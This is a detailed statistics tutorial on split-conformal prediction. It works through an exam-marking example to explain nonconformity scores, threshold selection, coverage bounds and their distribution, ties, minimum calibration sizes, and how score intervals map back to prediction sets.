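# Split-conformal prediction: how nonconformity scores become prediction sets

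## What split-conformal prediction does

Split-conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a margin of error around a model's predictions. It works with any model that predicts an output from an input, from a straight line to a large neural network, and does not change the model. The method uses a modest number of examples with known outputs to measure how large the model's errors tend to be. It then uses those errors to build a prediction set for each new input. This is a set of candidate outputs that contains the true one with at least a probability the user chose beforehand, such as 90%. The guarantee holds even for small samples and bad models, and it does not require the data to follow a normal curve or any other known distribution. The one real assumption is that the examples and the new case are exchangeable, which means roughly that they were equally likely to appear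 in any order.

Most prediction algorithms return a single value. In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues called this a "bare prediction" and complained that users must rely on past experience or rather loose theoretical bounds to judge how good it is. Suppose a model predicts that an expert would give an exam answer 64 marks out of 100, and the pass mark is 60. The predicted mark doesn't show how large the model's error is likely to be, which a teacher needs to know before relying on it. The teacher can pass the answer without reading it if the model is known to be nearly always within two marks, but should read it if the model is often off by fifteen.

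### The marking example and its terms

In the marking example, the input x is the text of an answer, and the output y is the whole number of marks the expert would give it. The model f predicts this mark as f(x), to one decimal place. The training set, used to fit f, is a large collection of answers that the expert marked earlier. The calibration set is 19 answers that the expert has marked since, so n = 19. None of these were used to fit f. Now a new, unmarked answer arrives.

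A nonconformity score, or score for short, is a number s(x, y) that is larger the worse the output y fits the input x according to the model. For marks, the obvious choice is the size of the error, |y − f(x)|. If the model predicts 64.0, a mark of 70 has a score of 6 and a mark of 30 has a score of 34. The choice of score determines the size and shape of the prediction sets, but the guarantee holds for any choice.

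The kth order statistic of a list of n numbers is the kth smallest. The τ-quantile of the list, for a fraction τ between 0 and 1, is the smallest value with at least a share τ of the list at or below it. This is the ⌈τn⌉th order statistic, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. For example, the 0.5-quantile of 19 scores is the 10th smallest.

The user sets the error rate α, an upper limit on the probability that the prediction set misses the true output. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true output, so an error rate of 10% means coverage of at least 90%.

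### The four steps

The procedure, much as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out, runs as follows.

1. Fit the model on the training set and fix the score function s.
2. Compute the score s(x, y) of each of the n calibration examples, using their known outputs.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest as the threshold q. If that number is larger than n, set q to infinity.
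4. For a new input x, admit to the prediction set every output y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose the model's 19 errors on the calibration answers, sorted, are 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7, 3.1, 3.6, 4.0, 4.5, 5.2, 5.8, 6.3, 7.1, 7.7, 8.6, 9.4, 11.0 and 16.5. With an error rate of 10%, step 3 gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 11.0. The model predicts 64.0 for the new answer, so the prediction set contains every whole mark from 53 to 75. The pass mark of 60 is well inside the set, so the teacher should read the answer.

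A lower error rate makes the set larger. At 5%, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, 16.5, and the set runs from 48 to 80. At 1%, the threshold would be the 20th smallest score, but there are only 19, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every mark from 0 to 100. That set is certain to contain the true mark but tells the reader nothing about it, so 19 marked answers are too few for an informative set at a 1% error rate.

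The third step uses n + 1 because the new answer also has a score, which is still unknown and is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking.

The threshold is set using 19 separate marked answers, rather than the many in the training set, because a model's errors on its own training data are usually too small. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) warned in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that intervals built from those errors can fall far short of their intended coverage. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised the training answers makes no errors on them, so the threshold would be zero and the interval around a new prediction would shrink to a single point.

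The coverage guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the prediction sets will be large. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the extreme case: if the scores are random noise, the prediction set is a random selection of the possible outputs, just large enough to reach the required coverage. So 90% coverage is no evidence that a model is good, and the size of the sets is better evidence.

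### What the guarantee means

Write C(X) for the prediction set at a new input X with true output Y. The guarantee is then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability P is taken over everything random, the earlier examples as well as the new one, as Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) note in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. If the whole marking exercise were repeated many times, each time with 19 fresh answers for the expert to mark, a fresh threshold and one new answer, the expert's mark would fall inside the set in at least 90% of the repetitions. Coverage may still be below 90% for long answers, or for answers in poor English, because a guarantee for each kind of answer would be conditional coverage, a much stronger property. The threshold of 11.0 may also cover less than 90% of all future answers, since the 19 answers used to set it may have been unusually easy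 to predict.

*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains the limits of such a guarantee in terms of betting. A 95% probability amounts to an offer to take either side of a bet at 19 to 1. It is safe to offer those odds on the set containing the true output before anyone has seen any data, but one may want to withdraw the offer after seeing the set. The clearest example in the paper is a problem with only two possible labels. A 95% set that contains both labels is certainly right, while an empty set, which some scores can produce, is certainly wrong. Both kinds of set are compatible with 95% coverage in the long run, but a sensible person who saw either one would no longer bet at 19 to 1.

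Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, imagined a patient with one of four diseases, A to D. An ordinary classifier returns B, and a probabilistic one returns B with a probability of 75%. A conformal method returns the set {B, D} at the 95% level, so the doctor knows which two diseases to separate by further tests. Bellotti and Zhao interpreted the set as meaning that this patient has B or D with 95% probability, but by Shafer and Vovk's argument that is too strong. The 95% is a property of the procedure that produced the set. For this patient, given these symptoms, the probability could be higher or lower.

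The 75% in the same example is a different sort of claim. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster put the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on fifty days, Bellotti and Zhao would accept the forecasts as calibrated if it rained on 38 of those days, but not if it rained on 20. The forecaster's probability of rain changes from day to day, whereas a conformal method keeps the probability fixed and changes the prediction set. Many neural networks output numbers that look like probabilities, but as Angelopoulos and Bates pointed out, nothing ensures that they are accurate. Split-conformal prediction can still use them to compute a score.

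A Bayesian credible set comes closer to what the bettor wanted. The analyst starts with prior probabilities and a model of how the data arise, updates on everything observed, and reports a set that holds, say, 90% of the resulting probability. That probability applies to the case in hand, but it is only as reliable as the prior and the model. Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote that Bayesian methods apply only when one knows exactly how the data are generated, which seems harsh. The two approaches also combine well. Shafer and Vovk suggested using prior beliefs to choose the score. The sets are then small if the beliefs are right and larger if they are wrong, but they keep their coverage either way.

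### Where the method came from

In 1941 the American statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to use the order statistics of a sample, which are its values in sorted order, as tolerance limits. These limits enclose at least a given share of a population with a given probability, whatever continuous distribution the population has. They don't depend on an input, so in the exam example they would give the same range of marks for every answer, good or bad.

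Modern work on conformal prediction began in 1998, when Alexander Gammerman, Volodya Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik found a way to measure confidence in the predictions of support vector machines, then a leading type of classifier. Gammerman and Vovk reworked the idea with Craig Saunders the following year, and it later became full conformal prediction.

Full conformal prediction avoids the problem of misleadingly low training errors without holding out any data. To decide whether a candidate output y belongs in the set for a new input, it adds the pair (new input, y) to the n known examples as if y were the true output. It refits the model on all n + 1 examples, computes their scores under the refitted model, and includes y if the added pair's score is no larger than the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest of the n + 1 scores. It repeats this for each candidate. Overfitting does not bias the comparison,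 because the model is fitted to the added pair as well as to the known examples. The score must not depend on the order of the examples, so in practice the fitting procedure must not depend on it either.

This method requires a lot of computation. The exam has 101 possible marks, so each new answer requires 101 refits, and a thousand answers require 101,000. A continuous output has infinitely many candidate values, so in practice one tries a grid of them. Shortcuts exist for linear regression and a few other models, but the method is impractical for a model that takes a week to fit.

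In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, proposed a method that fits the model only once. They divided the data into a "proper training set" and a calibration set, fitted the model on the first and computed the errors on the second. They called this the inductive form because it derives one rule from the data and applies it to every new case, whereas the earlier form started again for each one. They expected to lose some precision and tested how much on Boston house prices, using 382 houses for fitting, 99 for calibration and 25 for testing, over 100 different splits. At the 90% level, their better variant gave intervals with a median width of about $9,500, against $7,500 for the best refitting method they compared it with. At the 99% level, its intervals were narrower, at $15,600 against $18,800.

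The first of those comparisons probably overstates the disadvantage of splitting. The split intervals at the 90% level contained the true price 95.2% of the time. With 99 calibration scores and few ties among them, the theoretical coverage is 90%, so the intervals were wider than they needed to be.

Statisticians took up the method later. Lei and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in 2016 as simple, powerful and apparently overlooked. They called it "split conformal prediction" and released software for it, and their paper appeared in print in 2018. They emphasized that the procedure takes hardly more computation than fitting the model once. They also considered the problem that two people who split the same data differently will get different intervals. One remedy is to split N times, build each interval with an error rate of α/N and keep only the values that lie in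 all N intervals. Lei and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions this gives wider intervals than a single split, and they recommended splitting once.

Split-conformal prediction is a special case of the full method. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that if the score function is fixed before the calibration data come in, adding a candidate to those data doesn't change the function, so no refitting is needed and only the four steps above remain. Examples used for calibration can't be used for fitting, which can make the model somewhat worse and the sets wider. Even so, the split form is the most widely used version of conformal prediction, according to Angelopoulos and Bates.

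## Choosing the threshold: a prediction interval for the next score

Once the score function is fixed, it turns every calibration example into a single number, whether the example is an exam answer with its mark or an X-ray with its diagnosis. The problem is then to use n scores to find an interval that contains the next score with probability at least 1 − α. Only large scores count against an output, so the interval includes everything up to the threshold q. The prediction set contains the true output exactly when the true output's score falls in this interval.

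Suppose the expert marks a second batch of 19 answers, and the teacher calibrates on these instead of the first batch. The model's errors, sorted, are 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7, 3.1, 3.6, 4.0, 4.5, 5.1, 5.6, 6.2, 6.9, 7.7, 8.4, 9.2, 10.5 and 14.0. These errors divide the number line into 20 gaps, with one below the smallest error, 18 between neighbours and one above the largest. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, the next error would fall in each of the 20 gaps equally often, regardless of their widths.

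### Why every rank is equally likely

The calibration scores are S₁, …, Sₙ, and the next score is Sₙ₊₁. The rank of a score is its place when all n + 1 are sorted from smallest to largest. If the scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, Sₙ₊₁ has each rank from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1).

To prove this, we fix a rank j. Exactly one of the n + 1 scores has rank j, so the probabilities that S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ₊₁ have that rank add up to 1. Swapping two exchangeable scores doesn't change their joint distribution, so these probabilities are all equal, and each is 1/(n + 1).

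The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so the coverage guarantee doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed. It requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, and it fails if, say, the exam has become harder since the expert marked them. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, gives a stronger version, in which all possible orderings of the scores are equally likely. Rank tests, which compare groups using only the order of their values, rely on the same fact.

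### The threshold and the two bounds

Let q be the kth smallest calibration score. If the next score is below q, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, so its rank is k or lower. If it is above q, at least k calibration scores are below it, so its rank is higher than k. Hence

P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) = k/(n + 1).

For this to be at least 1 − α, k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α). The smallest whole number that qualifies is k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, the formula in step 3 of the procedure. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, and so less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage. This gives a bound on each side:

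1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper bound matters because a method that always returned every possible output would satisfy the lower bound. The upper bound limits coverage, not the size of the sets, but as Angelopoulos and colleagues put it, it does mean that a bad model's intervals are no wider than its errors make necessary.

With 19 scores and an error rate of 10%, k is 18 and the threshold is 10.5. At 5%, k is 19 and the threshold is 14.0. At 4%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 19.2, which rounds up to 20. There is no 20th score, so the threshold is infinite. Without ties, the coverage with 19 scores is a multiple of 5%, so a teacher who asks for 92% gets 95%.

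### Why the plain quantile covers too little

The plain (1 − α)-quantile of the calibration scores, the ⌈n(1 − α)⌉th smallest, can be too low a threshold. Its coverage is ⌈n(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which can fall below 1 − α. At an error rate of 1%, the plain quantile of the 19 errors is the largest, 14.0. It covers all 19 calibration answers, but the next error has a 5% chance of exceeding it, five times the limit the teacher set. At 10%, the plain quantile and the conformal threshold are both the 18th smallest score. With a 20th calibration answer they would differ. The plain quantile would still be the 18th smallest score, and its coverage would be 18/21, or 85.7%.

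The plain quantile is too low because it is fitted to the calibration scores, and the next score isn't one of them. The correction amounts to counting the new example as a miss in advance. The threshold must then satisfy

(calibration misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

A threshold of 10.5 misses one of the 19 answers, and (1 + 1)/20 is exactly 10%. At a 4% error rate, even a threshold that misses none of them fails, because (0 + 1)/20 is 5%. The correction matters less as n grows, because the plain quantile's shortfall in coverage is always less than 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 examples, the shortfall is under a tenth of a percentage point.

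### Ties

In the rank argument, we assumed that all scores are different. In the marking example, the marks are whole numbers and the predictions have one decimal place, so two errors can be equal. The lower bound still holds when there are ties, because the prediction set includes outputs whose score equals the threshold. But ties can raise coverage well above the target.

Suppose a classifier's top label is right 80% of the time, and a crude score is 0 for the top label and 1 for every other label. With many calibration examples, about a fifth of the scores are 1. For 90% coverage, the threshold is then 1, so every set contains every label and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that ties can raise the upper bound on coverage by at most the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. That probability is close to 1 here, so the bound doesn't limit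 coverage.

Kuchibhotla breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to every score, which makes the ranks equally likely again and the coverage exactly k/(n + 1). The drawback is that the contents of the set then depend partly on chance. In the classifier example, labels other than the top one would be included about half the time. Angelopoulos and Bates note that people usually skip this step in practice and accept the extra coverage.

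### The smallest usable calibration set

The threshold is finite only if k is at most n. This requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

An error rate of 10% needs at least 9 calibration examples, 5% needs 19, 1% needs 99, and one in a million needs 999,999. A better model or nonconformity score doesn't reduce these numbers.

This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about rare failures. If a model fails badly once in 10,000 cases, a calibration set of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing no such failure, in which case its scores can't be used to estimate how bad the failure would be. Extrapolating beyond the largest score, for example by fitting a normal curve, requires assuming that the curve is right where there are no data. Split-conformal prediction doesn't make that assumption, so it returns every possible output instead.

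### Coverage once the calibration set is fixed

At an error rate of 10%, the first batch of 19 answers gave a threshold of 11.0 and the second gave 10.5. The model is the same, so the two thresholds cannot both cover exactly 90% of future answers if any future errors fall between them. The guarantee holds only on average over such batches, but the teacher calibrates once and keeps that threshold. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) therefore treat the coverage of a given calibration set as a random quantity and study its whole distribution.

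Suppose the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and let F(t) be the probability that a score is at most t. Once the threshold q is fixed, its coverage is F(q). Applying F to the n calibration scores keeps their order and gives independent values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was. Since q is the kth smallest score, F(q) is the kth smallest of these uniform values. The coverage therefore has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whose density at c is proportional to cᵏ⁻¹(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Its mean is k/(n + 1), which matches the result of the rank argument, and its variance is k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

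For the teacher's 19 answers and an error rate of 10%, this is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.066. The chance of a really poor threshold is easy to work out by counting. Coverage is below 80% exactly when at least 18 of the 19 calibration scores come from the lowest 80% of the population, and the probability of that is

19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.083.

So about one teacher in twelve would get a threshold that covers less than 80% of future answers. By the same calculation, 42% of teachers would get less than the 90% coverage they asked for. Ties can only make these chances smaller. Ramos and colleagues calculated that using 30 examples would reduce the chance of coverage below 80% to about 4%.

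With 1,000 examples, k is 901 and the standard deviation falls to 0.0095. Coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of coverage falling Δ or more below 1 − α is at most e^(−2nΔ²). For a shortfall of ten percentage points with 1,000 examples, the bound is about two in a billion.

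The rule of thumb doesn't hold for very low error rates. With a target error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 examples, the threshold is the largest score, and the true error rate has a 13.5% chance of being more than twice the target.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) uses the Beta distribution to calculate how many calibration examples are needed to keep coverage close to its target with a chosen probability.

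| Target coverage | Within 5 points, probability 90% | Within 5 points, probability 99% | Within 1 point, probability 90% | Within 1 point, probability 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 170 | 418 | 4,326 | 10,611 |
| 90% | 90 | 227 | 2,429 | 5,958 |
| 95% | 22 | 97 | 1,270 | 3,132 |

Apart from the smallest entries, five times the precision takes roughly 25 times as many examples. High targets seem to need few examples partly because the table gives precision in percentage points, and one point is a fifth of a 5% error rate but only a twentieth of a 20% one.

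Full conformal prediction has no comparable guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a score for which, with probability close to α, the data produce a rule that misses every future output. Average coverage is still at least 1 − α because the misses are concentrated in a few unlucky datasets. The score is contrived, and ordinary scores may behave much better. Split conformal prediction prevents the problem when the data are independent draws.

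### Asking for more than an average

A user who wants a stronger guarantee than average coverage can ask for coverage of at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of drawing a calibration set that gives lower coverage. The threshold is then the kth smallest calibration score, where k is the smallest integer for which a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) variable falls below 1 − α with probability at most δ.

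With 1,000 examples, a 90% target and 95% confidence, k rises from 901 to 916. Average coverage is then 91.5%, so the sets are slightly larger than the ordinary guarantee requires. With 19 examples no k is high enough, because even a threshold set at the largest score has a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) of covering less than 90% of the population. At least 29 examples are needed, which lowers that chance to 4.7% (0.9²⁹), below the allowed 5%. These thresholds are the tolerance limits that Wilks described in 1941, applied to a model's scores.

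One can also fix the confidence level and solve for n, the amount of calibration data needed. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does this for sets of states that a dynamical system could reach, using the inverse of the Beta distribution function.

### Checking coverage on a test set

An evaluator who wants to check the coverage takes m test examples with known outputs and counts how many of the prediction sets contain them. The result is noisier than the Beta distribution alone implies. In the words of Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, finite samples "apply twice": the calibration set determines the true coverage, and the test set adds random error to the observed coverage. The number of test examples covered follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial whose success probability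 is itself drawn from a Beta distribution. The variance of the observed coverage is

k(n + 1 − k)(n + m + 1)/(m(n + 1)²(n + 2)).

For 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is 3.1 percentage points with 100 test examples, 1.3 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. An observed coverage of 86% on 100 test examples is therefore no reason to suspect a mistake. Using more than 10,000 test examples reduces the standard deviation very little, because almost all the remaining variation comes from the calibration set.

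The test results are also not independent, because they share a threshold. With the teacher's 19 answers, the first new answer has a probability of 18/20 of being covered. If it is covered, this suggests that the threshold is high, and Marques F. shows that the probability for the second answer rises to 19/21. If the first is not covered, the probability for the second falls to 18/21. The chance that the sets cover all of the first ten new answers is 42%, compared with 35% if the results were independent.

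Angelopoulos and Bates recommend pooling the calibration and test scores, splitting them at random many times and averaging the observed coverage, so that the result depends less on any single calibration set. With a 90% target, 1,000 examples on each side and 100 splits, the standard deviation of the average is 0.13 percentage points, so an average of 89% would almost certainly mean a programming error.

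That check only tests the code. Random splitting makes the calibration and test examples exchangeable, so the average coverage matches its target even if the data changed during collection. Boman argues that papers needn't report coverage because only chance or a faulty implementation can move it from its target. This is reasonable for a shuffled benchmark, but to find out whether the sets will cover next year's exam answers, the evaluator has to calibrate on older answers and test on newer ones.

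## From scores back to outputs: the inverse image

Calibration gives the teacher an interval of scores, but the teacher needs a set of marks. The last step of the procedure converts one into the other. For a score interval I and a new input x, the prediction set is

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) lies in I}.

Mathematicians call this set the inverse image, or preimage, of I. It is defined even when the score function has no inverse. Many outputs can have the same score, and the inverse image contains either all of them or none.

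The second batch of 19 answers gave a threshold of 10.5, so I contains every score up to 10.5. If the model predicts 72.0 for a new answer, the prediction set contains every y with |y − 72.0| ≤ 10.5, which is the range from 61.5 to 82.5, or the whole marks from 62 to 82.

### Why the coverage carries over

The true output Y is in C(X) exactly when its score s(X, Y) is in I, because that is the condition for membership. The two statements describe the same event, so they have the same probability:

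P(Y ∈ C(X)) = P(s(X, Y) ∈ I).

The rank argument shows that the right-hand side is at least 1 − α, so the left-hand side is too. This step is exact, so it loses no coverage. It doesn't use the scores of wrong outputs, although those scores determine how large the set is. Y is whatever the calibration examples recorded, so the teacher's set covers the expert's mark, not any hidden true quality of the answer.

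This argument applies to any kind of output. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, describe the score as a "one-dimensional projection" of the data and point out that the guarantee holds whatever space the data come from.

In *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021), for example, each output is a whole curve, such as the temperature over a day. Let g(t) be the predicted curve and w(t) the typical spread at time t, both computed from the training set. The score of a curve y is the largest value of |y(t) − g(t)|/w(t) over all times. This score is at most q exactly when the ratio is at most q at every time, so the inverse image consists of all curves that stay between g(t) − q·w(t) and g(t) + q·w(t) the whole time. On a graph this is a band, and it contains the entire true curve with probability at least 1 − α. Some other scores have inverse images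 that are hard to compute, but the coverage guarantee still holds for them.

The one technical condition is that the score must be measurable, which means that "the score is at most t" is an event with a well-defined probability for every number t. Scores with an ordinary formula meet this condition, and the exceptions are abstract constructions that someone would have to build deliberately. *Locally Adaptive Conformal Inference for Operator Models* (2025), where the outputs are again functions, allows any measurable score. *Adaptive inference with random ellipsoids through Conformal Conditional Linear Expectation* (2024) places the condition on the prediction set instead, which must be a measurable subset of the output space. Caprio (2025), in *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction*, needs a stronger version of the condition for full conformal prediction, so that the set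 is a well-defined random object and one can ask about its average size, for example.

### Intervals with two ends

The absolute error doesn't show whether a prediction was too high or too low. Suppose the teacher gives each error a sign by subtracting the prediction from the expert's mark. In the second batch, the errors 0.4, 1.3, 2.2, 3.1, 4.0 and 5.1 are positive and the other 13 are negative, so the model's predictions were usually too high. Its worst overestimate was 14.0 marks, compared with 5.1 for its worst underestimate.

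Very low and very high signed errors both indicate a poor fit, so a larger signed error doesn't always mean a worse fit. The interval therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit. These are the smallest and largest signed errors, −14.0 and 5.1. Adding them to a prediction of 72.0 gives a set from 58.0 to 77.1.

The coverage is again 90%, because 18 of the 20 equally likely gaps lie between the smallest and the largest error. In general, there are b − a gaps between the a-th and the b-th smallest of n scores. Without ties, the interval between them therefore contains the next score with probability

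(b − a)/(n + 1).

With ties, the probability is at least this high, as long as the interval includes its endpoints.

If we count −∞ as the 0th score and ∞ as the (n + 1)th, the ordinary threshold is the case a = 0. With 19 answers and 90% coverage, b − a must be 18, so a can be 0, 1 or 2. The interval then contains errors up to 4.0, errors from −14.0 to 5.1, or errors from −10.5 upwards. For a prediction of 72.0, these give marks up to 76.0, marks from 58.0 to 77.1, and marks of 61.5 or more. A teacher who only wants to know whether the answer might fall below the pass mark of 60 should use the last interval, because it puts all its allowance for error on the low side.

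The teacher has to choose a and b before seeing the calibration scores. To see why, suppose the scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the coverage of an interval equals its length. Someone who computes several intervals with the same b − a and keeps the shortest then keeps the one with the lowest coverage. Each interval covers (b − a)/(n + 1) on average, so the shortest covers less than that on average.

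### Empty sets, pieces and holes

The sets so far have been unbroken ranges, but an inverse image need not be one, and it can even be empty. Suppose a classifier's score for a label is minus the probability it assigns to that label, and the threshold is −0.6. The set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.6. If the labels for an image have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the set is empty.

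The same can happen when the output is a number. For models that predict an interval, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a score equal to the signed distance from y to the interval, which is negative when y is inside. A threshold of −3 means the model's intervals were wider than necessary, so the method moves both ends inwards by 3. An interval from 60 to 80 becomes 63 to 77. An interval from 70 to 75 becomes empty, because its lower end would be 73 and its upper end 72. *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes* (2025) uses a score of this kind for data that record only a range for each output, and extends it to starting sets made of several intervals.

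A set in several pieces can be useful. For example, an expert's mark for an answer may depend on whether the expert accepts an unusual reading of the question. One model predicts 50, which assumes the expert will reject the reading, and another predicts 75, which assumes the expert will accept it. Let the score be the distance from the mark y to the nearer prediction. With a threshold of 6, the set consists of 44 to 56 and 69 to 81, and leaves out the marks in between, which the expert is unlikely to give. If the threshold is 12.5 or more, the two pieces join.

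Holes are easy to produce by mistake. Suppose the teacher returns to absolute errors but uses the interval from the smallest, 0.4, to the largest, 14.0. This interval also contains 18 of the 20 gaps, so its coverage is 90%. For a prediction of 72.0, the inverse image is 58.0 to 71.6 together with 72.4 to 86.0. It contains 28 whole marks, compared with 21 for the ordinary set, but leaves out 72, the predicted mark. The guarantee does not prevent this, so for a score that measures misfit, the interval should have no lower end.

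### Changing the score

If the teacher squares the absolute errors, the threshold becomes 10.5², or 110.25. The set of marks with (y − 72.0)² ≤ 110.25 still runs from 61.5 to 82.5. Any strictly increasing transformation g of the scores leaves the prediction set unchanged. It keeps the scores in the same order, so the new threshold is g(q), and g(s) ≤ g(q) exactly when s ≤ q.

Scores with different formulas can therefore be equivalent. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of outputs that follow a normal distribution centered on the prediction, with the same spread for every input. The lower an output's probability density, the larger its absolute error, so a score based on density gives the same prediction sets as the absolute error.

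A transformation that merges different scores can make the set larger. If the teacher rounds each error up to a multiple of 5, the threshold rises from 10.5 to 15 and the set runs from 57 to 87. Squaring the signed errors also merges scores, because −5 and 5 both become 25.

Rescaling by input, however, can change the ranking of the calibration examples. Suppose the teacher divides each error by the typical error for answers of that length, which is 2 marks for short answers and 8 for long ones. An error of 6 on a short answer then gets a score of 3, while an error of 10 on a long answer gets 1.25, so the larger error has the smaller score. If the new threshold is 1.9, the sets extend 3.8 marks either side of the prediction for short answers and 15.2 for long ones, instead of 10.5 for both.

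Dividing the scores for a single answer by a fixed positive number leaves its possible marks in the same order, but changes how its scores compare with those of answers with different inputs. Adding a term that depends only on the input has a similar effect. Tibshirani and colleagues note that when the spread σ(x) varies, the normal curve leads to the score (y − f(x))²/(2σ(x)²) + log σ(x). Compared with dividing the error by σ(x) alone, adding the logarithm makes the sets narrower where the spread is large.

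### Enlarging and trimming

If a set D contains all of C, it contains the true output whenever C does, so its coverage is at least as high. The teacher can therefore round the interval [61.5, 82.5] outwards to [60, 85], and a user with a classifier can add the most probable label to every empty set. Someone who can't compute an inverse image exactly can use any set that contains it.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, apply this reasoning to an attacker who can alter an image by a limited amount before the classifier receives it. For each label, they bound the lowest and highest scores that any permitted change could produce. The labels whose lower bound is at most q form an enlarged set, and those whose upper bound is at most q form a smaller one. Whatever the attacker does, the ordinary set lies between these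 two, so its coverage under attack lies between theirs.

Trimming has no such protection. Suppose the teacher finds the sets too wide and always cuts them to 7 marks below the prediction and 8 above. Only 14 of the 19 errors in the second batch were in that range, so the true coverage is probably well below 90%. Keeping only the outputs that two 90% sets share can reduce coverage to 80% if the sets miss in different cases. Picking the narrowest set after calibration carries a similar risk. *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) describes a procedure that does this with sets from K algorithms, all calibrated on the same data. The rank argument applies to each of the K sets but not to the one the procedure selects.

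Removing outputs that cannot occur is always safe. For example, a prediction of 95.0 gives a range from 84.5 to 105.5, and the teacher can reduce this to the whole marks from 85 to 100, because the expert gives only whole marks and never more than 100.

### What a single score hides

Reducing each output to one number loses information, though it doesn't harm coverage. For a prediction of 72.0, marks of 62 and 82 both have an absolute error of 10, so the prediction set must include both or neither. Yet in the second batch the expert's mark was never more than 5.1 above the prediction, while it was more than 5.1 below it eight times. The marks from 78 to 82 are in the set only because of errors in the opposite direction.

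A score can avoid some of this waste, and it may be easier to find one by starting with the sets. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (2019) describes the general approach. For each input, the user chooses a family of sets, indexed by a number t, that only grow as t increases. The score of an output is the smallest t whose set contains it. Calibration then picks one index q, and the prediction set is the set with that index.

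Suppose the teacher knew from earlier marking that the model overshoots about twice as far as it undershoots. The teacher could then use the ranges from f(x) − 2t to f(x) + t. The score of a mark above the prediction is its distance from the prediction, and the score of a mark below is half its distance. For the second batch, the 18th smallest score is 5.25, which comes from the error of −10.5. For a prediction of 72.0, the set runs from 61.5 to 77.25 and contains 16 whole marks, compared with 21 for the absolute error and 20 for the interval from −14.0 to 5.1. However, the guarantee would no longer apply if the teacher had chosen the factor of two by looking at these 19 errors.

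Scores and nested families are interchangeable. Given a score, the sets {y : s(x, y) ≤ t} grow with t. The 2019 paper also proves that every full conformal set has an equivalent nested family, so neither formulation is more general. The only complication is that some families may have no smallest index whose set contains a given output. With open ranges, for example, an output at the edge of one set belongs to every larger set but not to that one. This matters only when scores tie, and including the endpoints avoids it.

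Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, use nested sets for medical images in which a model marks the pixels of a structure such as a polyp. They enlarge the model's outline one layer of pixels at a time, and the score is the number of layers needed before the outline contains a chosen share of the true pixels. The prediction set is formally a set of possible outlines, but the enlarged outline is a convenient way to report it. At 90% coverage, capturing 90% of a polyp's pixels took an average of 6 layers and made the marked area about 1.25 times as large. Capturing 99.9% took an average of 22.5 layers and doubled the area.

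They also tried another family, which adds pixels in order of the probability the model gives them. For a 90% share of the pixels, it did slightly better than adding layers, with areas 1.22 times as large as the model's own. For a 99% share, its areas were almost nine times as large as the model's own, compared with 1.8 times for added layers. Both families have the same guarantee, so it can't be used to choose between them.

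### Prediction sets as tests

One can also decide on each output separately, with a statistical test. For a candidate output y, count the calibration scores that are at least as large as s(x, y), and define

p(y) = (1 + the number of such scores)/(n + 1).

The p-value p(y) is the probability of a score at least as extreme as that of the candidate y, if y is an ordinary case. The prediction set contains every y with p(y) > α.

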